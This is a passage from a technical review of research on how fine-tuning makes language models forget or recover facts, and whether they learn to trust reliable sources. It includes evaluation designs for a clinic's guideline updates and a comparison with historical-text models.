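Learning new facts might make a model forget old ones because it has run out of capacity, because it has been trained to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer, or because similar facts interfere with each other. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented places and the countries they were in. One version used names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both versions.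 Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but by only about 4 points after it learned a million identifiers.

Fine-tuning also did more damage when the new places had more name-like names. With 10,000 new places, the drop was 10.3 points for name-like names, 7.2 for names with one piece swapped for a bit of identifier, 3.8 for names with two pieces swapped, and 2.1 for identifiers. Before fine-tuning, the base model's internal states for the four kinds of name ranked in the same order by similarity to its states for real cities.

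Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory in which every subject has a key, the list of numbers that represents it. A training step of size η that links a new subject to its answer also changes the scores for an old subject. To a first approximation, the score of answer *y* for the old subject changes by

η · a_y · ρ,

where a_y depends on how *y* relates to the new answer and ρ is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece goes up slightly for Milan too. After enough steps like this, Greece can overtake Italy. The identifiers push just as hard, but their keys overlap less with Milan's.

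Drugs in the same class often have similar names by design, as lisinopril and ramipril do, so teaching the model about a batch of new drugs could damage its answers about established ones in that class. The clinic's referral codes look more like the random identifiers and are probably safer to add. None of the experiments used drug names, so the clinic would have to check this itself.

Despite the result for identifiers, capacity can matter when a model is nearly full. If there are about 200 possible countries, a million such facts take roughly 8 million bits. A model of this size can probably hold at least 3 billion, based on the 2 to 4 bits per weight that *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites from earlier work. That paper's experiments used much smaller models that were nearly full. A model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, could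 improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one pretrained on far less text could improve its Spanish with almost no loss.

Where there was room, Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with replay, which includes earlier training text alongside the new. The clinic doesn't have its base model's pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that begins a text and collected what it produced. While teaching it a chip-design language, they also penalised changes in its predictions on this text, again using KL divergence. The model's scores on three tests of general knowledge barely fell. Replaying another developer's pretraining data with the ordinary next-token loss was worse than no replay, perhaps because the model had two new kinds of text to learn.

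A low learning rate also reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more training steps, whereas replay allowed a high rate. The clinic would have to remove passages about knee surgery from the replay text, because they would train the model to keep the old advice.

### Twenty facts, one after another

Guidelines change often, so the clinic will have to update its model repeatedly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two formats, and in the other they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers,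 consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

A further experiment suggests that whether a model retains a fact depends more on how it is trained afterward than on how it learned the fact. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the teaching method separately at each stage. When they taught the ten later facts through repeated statements, accuracy on the original was 9.0 percent if the model had learned it by repetition and 7.8 percent if it had learned it from varied examples. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, accuracy on the original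 was 47.8 and 44.2 percent, respectively. So even if the clinic teaches its knee advice with varied examples, a later update that teaches asthma facts by repetition could still damage it.

Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did. The researchers didn't control for this, so part of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates. Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty updates.

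O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether the lost facts had left any trace. For each fact they took one sentence stating it and followed the sentence's probability:

S = (ln p_end − ln p_start) / (ln p_learned − ln p_start).

Here p_start is the probability before any training, p_learned is the probability just after the model learned the fact, and p_end is the probability after all twenty updates. S is 1 if the whole gain survives and 0 if none does. Across three runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact, and the median S in those cases was 0.69. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so the newer facts may have interfered with recall of the older ones.

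This suggests that the facts were still in the model, but the researchers did not show that anything could recover the answers. A model can also assign a high probability to a sentence without being able to use the fact in it, as the biography experiments showed.

O'Neill and colleagues implanted all of these facts by fine-tuning, so neither the 1 percent nor the 69 percent measures what happens to knowledge learned from web text in pretraining. The difference probably matters, because *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, deliberate attempts at removal make fine-tuned knowledge collapse much faster than pretrained knowledge. If this applies more widely, the model is less likely to lose the antibiotic dose than O'Neill and colleagues' figures suggest, and the six-week advice is harder to remove.

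### Forgetting that reverses

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 true facts from pretraining, such as where companies have their headquarters, while training it on documents about something else. One set described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other described real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. Before this training, the model got 87 percent of the old facts right.

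| New facts | Training step | Old facts, % correct | Old facts after removing one direction, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 |

With invented people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed before the model had learned more than a few of the new ones. It partly recovered as the model learned the rest, even though the old facts never appeared in the training text, and then began to decline slowly. With real products, accuracy on the old facts never recovered.

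Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that affects all facts at once. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make the new answers more likely in general, which shifts the internal states for old and new facts in the same direction. The new answers become more likely than the old ones, even though the states still differ from one another much as before. Once the model has learned each invented person separately, the shared shift no longer helps and starts to interfere. The network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared part shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Training therefore reverses the shift. For real products, the shift remains useful because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the old facts stay hidden.

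The last column of the table comes from a direct test of this account. The researchers took the change that training had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its largest single component:

W ← W − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

where u₁ and v₁ give the component's direction and σ₁ its size. This brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access. The edit isn't a free repair, because at step 400 it also cut accuracy on the new product facts from 100 to 66 percent.

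The clinic's facts are more like the facts about products than those about invented people, since a drug's class gives clues to its dose and side effects. The clinic therefore shouldn't expect more training alone to bring back lost answers. But Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and their two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues measured how long hidden knowledge survives. They pretrained a small model on English and French passages and then trained it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth update, but its internal handling of French stayed intact until about then. It recovered French immediately if they put French back into the training before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards.

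Their experiments with an artificial grammar explain the delay. A consistent push moves a weight by about ηt after *t* steps at learning rate η, whereas random fluctuations move it by only about η√t. Consistent pushes suppress the unwanted output, in a time proportional to 1/η. Random drift erases what lies behind it, in a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to erasure. This ties the clinic's two problems together, since the gentle training that protects the antibiotic dose also preserves the six-week advice. (Luo and colleagues' main experiments only narrowed the training data. They didn't contradict anything the model had learned, as the knee guideline does.)

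### Whether suppressed knowledge comes back

Nguyen and colleagues saw outdated answers return after an unrelated update. Research on unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget something, has found similar results for knowledge from pretraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of business and then undid the suppression by training it on other subjects, such as chemistry. It also reports that similar sentence structure predicts such recoveries better than similar subject matter. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also reports that erased associations can return after training on unrelated material.

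Further training can bring suppressed knowledge back even when the new text never mentions it. It is much less clear how often this happens to advice that newer text has contradicted, as opposed to knowledge that researchers tried to delete.

### What to test before and after training

The clinic should write its test questions before training and record the base model's answer to each one, because an average score can hide a lot of forgetting. Suppose that a model gets 300 of 400 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 40 answers have gone from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right. The average hasn't changed, yet a doctor who relied on one of the first 40 is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count these changes question by question and subtract the number expected from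 guessing:

F_true = F − (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1),

where F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, each *a* is an overall accuracy and *k* is the number of options. (If the result is negative, they set it to zero.) In the example, F is 10 percent, guessing accounts for about 2 points, and some 8 percent of the questions show real forgetting.

Harmon and colleagues used this method to compare general Qwen2.5 models with versions that had gone through continued pretraining on code or mathematics. They found low to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematics models and somewhat less in larger ones. The losses were greater in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where half of the training set was unknown facts. The clinic would probably see results closer to Harmon and colleagues' after training on a large, mixed corpus.

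The questions should cover facts close to the guidelines, such as older drugs in the same classes as the new ones, and facts far from medicine. Some should be questions that the base model gets right only part of the time, since that knowledge is the most easily lost. The test also needs to be large enough to detect small losses. If the base model answered 200 questions correctly, a 2 percent loss is four wrong answers, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the same loss is 20 wrong answers, and the margin of error is about one percentage point.

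When an answer has gone wrong, the clinic should find out whether the model has lost the fact or only stopped giving it. Sometimes only the format is wrong. Harmon and colleagues describe a coding model that answered a question about an American president and then went on to write program code. The clinic can reword the question, add a few worked examples to the prompt, and compare the probability the tuned model gives the correct answer with the base model's. It can also briefly retrain a copy of the tuned model on half of the lost facts and see whether it recovers the other half. If it does, the problem is mostly access, and replay may fix it. Otherwise, the clinic may have to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and train more gently.

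For the twelve reversals, the clinic should look for the opposite result. It can measure how probable the six-week answer still is in the tuned model, using several wordings of the question, even if the model never gives that answer. Then it can train a copy for a few hundred steps on unrelated text, such as the next batch of guidelines, and ask all the knee questions again. If the copy returns to the six-week answer, the clinic should add more varied text about the new advice to its training set and repeat the test before releasing the update.

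## Whether the model learns to prefer the trusted sources

So far the clinic has had to fix its twelve reversals one at a time. It would save a lot of work if the model learned the general rule that guidelines are more reliable than patient forums and should be followed wherever the two disagree. The model would also handle next year's reversals better than if it had only learned sentences from the guidelines, in which case the clinic would have to fix those one at a time too.

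The next-token loss doesn't directly reward a model for preferring trusted sources, because it scores a sentence from a medical journal the same way as one from a forum. But knowing which sources are reliable can help the model predict other text, so it might learn this indirectly.

### Two tags and two stages of training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can learn to prefer trusted sources. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later text, although nobody designed it to. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz". Some training texts were definitions, each with a tag, an alias and a real name.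 The tags were meaningless six-letter strings, two of which each stood for a different source.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, as separate texts, on questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers were true of the person it named. For example, if it linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". The answers never matched definitions with the unreliable tag. Learning a definition therefore helped the model predict the answers only if the definition had the reliable tag.

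In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. It then answered questions about a new alias better if the alias's definition had carried the reliable tag. The model's loss on the two kinds of definition was practically the same, so it had learned both equally well but used the ones with the reliable tag more. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it must have come from the first stage.

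The researchers also varied how often each tag was right. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. The more reliably a tag indicated a good definition, the more the model relied on it. At 95 percent, it relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the answers.

The effect was small, and in the Pythia family it became noticeable only at about a billion weights. It mostly vanished unless the real name came last in the definition. It is still unclear why, when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The first stage may have mainly taught it to discount the unreliable source, but when the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

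### Two news sources that disagree

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources that were closer to real publications. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, and wrote conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, one attributed to each outlet. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers defined TechNews's reliability as the share of these unattributed descriptions that agreed with it. After fine-tuning GPT-3, they asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting descriptions.

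| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When TechNews was 75 percent reliable, the model followed it far more than 75 percent of the time. We would expect this if the model assigned TechNews's version a somewhat higher probability each time and then gave the more probable answer. A modest difference in reliability can therefore be enough for the model to follow the more reliable source in nearly every conflict.

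The model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on the more reliable description, for instance by answering in German, their early results were inconclusive. A doctor's request for a discharge plan is more like acting on a description than recalling one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in both experiments the model infers how reliable a source is by finding the best explanation for how the source's statements fit the rest of the training data.

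### How a tag could change what the model learns

The likeliest mechanism comes from the way training updates the weights. If the model takes a step of size η to reduce its loss on a definition, its loss on a related question changes by about

−η ∇L(definition) · ∇L(question).

Learning the definition also improves the model's answer when the two gradients point in similar directions, but leaves the answer unchanged when they are at right angles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients during the first stage, using definitions the model had not trained on. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. The reason is less clear. Training in small batches is thought to favour aligned gradients, and the effect did weaken as the batches grew, but the model's accuracy on everything else also fell.

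Alternatively, the model might store definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learn to draw on one set when it answers. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal state while it answered questions, but with the standard word order, the probes could not predict which tag a definition had carried. So the model probably doesn't use information about the source at that point. If the same is true of larger models, the clinic can't rely on its model to identify where a piece of advice came from.

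### Why famous names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the sources in their synthetic documents mattered little compared with consistency and directness. They had a language model rewrite the finished documents in several versions, including one that named well-known people and institutions, one that named believable fictional ones, and one that removed every affiliation. Models trained on these three versions accepted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday wording lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

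These results don't contradict the tag experiments, because the training data differed in several ways. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting accounts of the same chatbot, whereas the synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so training never required the model to favor one source over another. The tag experiments also gave the model many examples of each source's reliability, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever reputation the famous names had gained in pretraining. Finally, a tag is an easy cue to learn because it always takes the same form and sits next to the claim, while a professor's name may appear anywhere in a 500-token article.

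Credibility may also have had little effect because there were so many documents. Tens of thousands of documents can teach a model most plausible claims regardless of the source named, and a famous name might matter more if there were only ten. An experiment with a few documents on each side of a dispute, attributed to sources of different standing, would help distinguish between these explanations.

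The clinic's corpus resembles the synthetic documents in the relevant ways. All of it comes from reputable bodies, so it contains no unreliable sources for comparison and no evidence that guidelines are right when forums are wrong. Training on trusted sources alone therefore probably won't teach a model to prefer them.

The clinic could add the missing contrast by starting every guideline with the same short label, including some forum posts with a different label, and adding unlabelled questions whose answers agree with the guidelines. The forum posts, like the replay text described earlier, should leave out the twelve reversals. This would be an experiment, though, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and the effect may be weaker in a real corpus.

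### Labelling sources during pretraining

A developer who pretrains a model from scratch can label all the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much such labels could help, using invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, with each person's facts appearing 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. The junk reduced the number of useful facts the model could store by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two. With the token and 300 repetitions instead of 100, there was no reduction.

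They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model wasn't told in advance which label was the good one and worked it out from the text. But the biographies were junk because they were repeated too rarely to be worth storing, not because they were false, so the model learned which label marked text that would come up again. Old advice that appears on hundreds of forum pages would also count as worth storing.

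Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They placed each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of pretraining, computed the loss only on the page itself, and dropped the labels for the last 10 percent. A model with 1.6 billion weights then did as well on ten standard tests as one trained without labels on 50 percent more data. The final stage was necessary, because a model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 percent when tested without them, compared with 55.7 percent for ordinary training.

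The gain had little to do with the sources' reputation. The benefit was the same when the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, so that "en.wikipedia.org" became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The strings still showed which pages belonged together, and that grouping produced the gain.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then showed that quality scores do help if they are fine enough. These are the changes in average test score, in percentage points, compared with unlabelled training:

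| Label before each page | Study | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Gao and colleagues | +1.0 |
| Random string for each domain | Gao and colleagues | +1.0 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | Gao and colleagues | +0.5 |
| Full web address | Fan and colleagues | +1.0 |
| Quality score, three levels | Fan and colleagues | −0.1 |
| Quality score, fine steps | Fan and colleagues | +0.6 |

A simple "trusted" label might therefore do little. However, Fan and colleagues used only pages that had already passed a quality filter, and a label that separated guidelines from forum posts would mark a sharper difference. Combining the address with the fine score gave no lasting benefit over using either alone.

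Labels can also steer a model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions, their model answered 60.9 percent correctly, compared with 53.6 percent when they used the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. The weights were the same both times, so the model had knowledge it used under one label but not the other. This is useful for a developer who controls the prompt, but it also means the less reliable answers are still in the model.

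Some developers now label sources. The technical report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each pretraining text. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping such labels in news text gave a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. It suggests doing the same with publication dates. For the clinic, date labels may matter more than quality labels, because the six-week advice was once in reputable guidelines too. A label that only separates journals from forums doesn't show which of two journal articles is out of date.

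### When a document in the prompt disagrees with the weights

A developer who can't relabel the pretraining data may put the trusted document in the prompt and hope that it prevails. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how a suggestion in the prompt combines with what a model would have answered anyway. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and sampled hundreds of answers to each question. If *p* is the probability of the suggested answer without the hint and *p*′ the probability with it, then approximately

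ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + Δ.

On average, Δ was about the same for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. It was larger when the hint was attributed to a professor than to a friend or, in another version, "my dog". It also varied a great deal between questions.

Suppose that a guideline passage behaves in the same way and has a Δ of 2. If the weights give the new knee advice a probability of 0.1, the passage raises it to 0.45, and the model still recommends six weeks more often than not. If fine-tuning has already brought the new advice to 0.5, the same passage raises it to 0.88. Retrieval and fine-tuning can therefore work together where neither would be enough. (A full passage from a guideline gives reasons and will probably have more influence than a one-line hint.)

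The difficulty is that Δ depends too little on whether the source deserves it. In a further test of two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a predictor and stated how often it was right. For a question with four options and a predictor that is right with probability *r*, Bayes' rule gives

Δ = ln(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero at 25 percent, where the predictor is only guessing, and negative below that. Yet both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0 percent, which means the suggestion must be wrong. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have increased Δ by 5.89, but Δ increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

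The models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was not the right one, but they were much worse at inferring that they should do so from a low accuracy figure. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had an average Δ of 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25 to 34 percent. When the researchers put hints inside a mock retrieved page, a warning not to trust the page reduced the hints' influence but did not remove it. These models have only a few billion weights, and larger ones may do better. But the SMeL Test, a 2025 benchmark of whether models filter out untrustworthy text in their prompts, found no model that did so consistently, even among much larger commercial ones.

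Models do respond to how credible one source seems relative to another. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. Models that changed their answer mostly sided with whichever the prompt presented as more trustworthy. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found that most relied more on documents than on users, but were poor at telling helpful information from harmful. Fine-tuning on varied examples of such conflicts made models considerably better at this, which suggests that the clinic could train the skill directly.

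Models judge sources partly by signs that are poor guides to reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability. They also used outside evidence better on subjects where their own answers were already accurate. A clinic wants the opposite, because doctors most need the documents for rare conditions that the model knows little about.

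Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for trusted sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and things. Nearly all the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to it. Naming two users above a single copy of the table had far less effect, and the models stayed with the government's table, so they were responding to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it.

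The clinic's document store could easily cause this problem. A search about the knee might return the new guideline and three older leaflets that copied the six-week rule from one another. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Fine-tuning a small model to give the same answer with and without the duplicate cut the effect of repetition by nearly 80 percent. For the clinic, removing the old leaflets would be simpler than fine-tuning.

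Tools that check answers against documents don't necessarily solve the problem either. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting evidence but gives every document equal weight. In a preliminary experiment, a model judged each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, and the score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### A test that changes only the source

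In 2023, Google researchers proposed measuring trusted source alignment, or how often a model agrees with professional fact-checkers' verdicts on disputed claims. The largest version of PaLM 2 agreed about 80 percent of the time. But a model can agree with fact-checkers because the correct claim was common in its training data, even if it has no preference for fact-checkers as a source. Measuring preference requires keeping the claims the same and changing who makes them.

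Schuster and colleagues provide a way to do this for documents in the prompt. They first show the model two conflicting passages, A and B, with no sources, and record the probability that it chooses A. Then they add the sources:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

They run each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever passage comes first. They use the model's answer probabilities instead of asking it which source is more credible, because its stated judgment can differ from its answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated judgments significantly favoured the opposite source from the one their answers favoured.

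In the knee example, the clinic should also swap which source gives which advice. Suppose the model chooses the new advice 90 percent of the time when a guideline recommends it and a forum post recommends the old six weeks. If that falls to 30 percent when the forum post has the new advice and the guideline has the old, the source matters a great deal. If it only falls to 88 percent, the model is following what it had already learned about knees. Some cases should also attribute an obvious error to the guideline, such as a dose ten times too high. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends counting unwarranted switches along with warranted ones, so that a model doesn't score well just by following the label.

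A different version can test whether the preference affects learning. The clinic would invent 200 medical devices and write two incompatible claims about each, such as a battery life of four years and one of nine, in the same style and length. It would train one copy of the model on the four-year claim under a guideline label and the nine-year claim under a forum label, and a second copy on the same texts with the labels swapped. It would then ask both copies about the devices without mentioning a source.

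If the labels make no difference, each copy will choose the guideline's version about half the time, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The clinic again needs the base model's result for comparison, because pretraining alone may have taught the model to favour text that looks like a guideline.

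## Fine-tuning compared with pretraining on the same kind of source: historical texts

The clinic can compare its tuned model with the base model, but it has no model that learned medicine from guidelines alone, which is the strictest reading of "trained on reputable sources". Researchers who work with historical texts can make both comparisons, because some fine-tune web-trained models on texts from a period and others pretrain models on such texts from random weights.

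Old text also makes leftovers from the web easy to recognise. If the clinic's model gives the right dose, the fact could have come from a guideline or from a web page. If a model fine-tuned on books from 1750 to 1820 mentions the place where police keep towed cars, it must have learned about that in pretraining. And several models have read almost nothing modern. GPT-1914, TypewriterLM and Talkie 1930 cover English, while *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models pretrained on text from before 1918 and lists others, such as the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. (The historians' task is much bigger than the clinic's. They want a model without a century of later knowledge, and the clinic wants to change twelve pieces of advice.)

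### Passing for 1910

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a small language model to guess publication dates. They then compared the guessed dates of the real continuations with those of each model's continuations, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is

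JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Kaplan and colleagues used as a penalty. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2. (The researchers don't state which they used.) Suppose that the judge dates 90 percent of the real passages to before 1950. With natural logarithms, a model with 10 percent of its passages in that range would have a divergence of 0.37, and one with 86 percent would have a divergence of about 0.002.

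GPT-4o had a divergence of 0.310 when its prompt gave the book's date and one example, and 0.350 with twenty examples. The divergence was 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period, and 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The fine-tuned model isn't necessarily more authentic than GPT-1914, because its training passages came from the same ten years as the test, while GPT-1914's training books spanned 35 years. The judge also only estimates dates, probably from coarse features of style. It could date an answer that blamed beriberi on poor nutrition to 1910 if the prose fit the period, even though doctors then often blamed a fungus.

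The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. Besides beriberi, these included Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and a 1913 description of a colourful sunrise on the moon, written before anyone had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, and tested it on the rest. Experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the real passage. They chose it 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent.

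Fine-tuning cost $29.50 and made a large difference, since experts guessing at random would have chosen each answer 25 percent of the time. But the experts still chose the real passage nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. They could have been reacting to wording or to content, so the test doesn't show how much knowledge of later periods the model retained.

### The same books used both ways

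In the most direct comparison, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same texts for pretraining and fine-tuning. They sorted books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million training tokens for each. For every period, they pretrained a 345-million-weight model from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a variant of LoRA.

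They then gave the models sentences with the last word missing. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the year in which each missing word first appeared in that sense, so the researchers knew which senses were too new for a model's training text. They counted a sentence as completed if the right word was among the model's top 100 guesses. "Leakage" is the share of the too-new senses that a model completes. Since a more fluent model completes more sentences of every kind, they also calculated

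normalised leakage = (share of later senses completed) / (share of earlier senses completed).

The fine-tuned models leaked more than the small models on both measures. For example, one sentence was about police towing a car to a "car pound", a sense first recorded in 1970. The model fine-tuned on books from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the small model pretrained on the same books didn't rank it in its top 100.

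Some apparent leakage is just a good guess. The small model for 1750 to 1820 ranked "line" 14th as the last word of a sentence ending with "the end of the line", used in a figurative sense that dates from 1948. That phrase never appears in the model's training text, but older uses of "line", such as a family line, were apparently enough. The sentence about towing also makes a modern completion more likely because it mentions police and cars. It is still a reasonable test of override, since a doctor's question may also resemble the web pages that the clinic wants its model to disregard.

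Fine-tuning barely changed some predictions. For a sentence about a pig disease that people called "cholera", the original Llama model ranked the missing word 8th, and all five fine-tuned versions ranked it between 11th and 19th, whichever period they had trained on. In the small models pretrained on historical texts, the rank ranged from 12th to outside the top 100 as the meaning of "cholera" shifted towards one human disease. But the small models were less fluent, scoring 70 to 74 percent on a grammar test where the fine-tuned models reached 84 percent.

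### Period wording and period knowledge

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates tests of wording from tests of knowledge more clearly. Its benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question includes a description of its source, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. In cloze questions, the model supplies a missing phrase or sentence. In generation questions, it writes what a particular kind of author or character might have said. The 234 knowledge questions test facts and inferences, and include some questions that nobody could have answered at the time. In one of these, the model must take the position of a 1924 radio textbook and name the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The right answer is "insufficient information", because such antennas didn't exist until the 1940s.

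For models with published weights, the researchers calculated the probability of each possible answer and checked whether the model gave the highest one to the real answer. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
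| Talkie 1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |

The untuned Qwen model did worse than guessing on cloze questions, where each real answer competes with three to seven wrong ones. The answers are long enough that their probability depends mostly on wording, and the model gave modern wording a higher probability. Fine-tuning on 14.6 million tokens from 119 books largely corrected this. The score on knowledge questions fell by 2.6 points, but that is only about six questions and could easily be chance. The model therefore learned to write like the period without gaining measurable general knowledge of it. It may still have learned facts from the 119 books, since the benchmark used none of them.

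Talkie 1930 gives an idea of what pretraining adds. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, pretrained this model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They pretrained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on web text. Talkie beat its twin by 21 points on cloze questions and by 10 points, or about 23 questions, on knowledge. The fine-tuned Qwen model came close to Talkie in wording but was level with the web-trained twin in knowledge.

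Talkie's training data contained about 18,000 times as much historical text as Qwen's fine-tuning set, and Talkie is a larger model, so more fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap, though probably not all of it. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a 2022 study of eight tasks in which continued pretraining recovered only part of the accuracy that models lose on text from another time. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard modern tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves this difference, and Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

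### Modern models write better answers

The ranking changes completely when models write their own answers. For these, the *Chronologic* researchers had Claude models compare each answer with real ones and, on harder questions, with wrong ones too. They also trained two style judges, one to estimate dates and the other to tell human writing from a model's. All scores run from 0 to 100:

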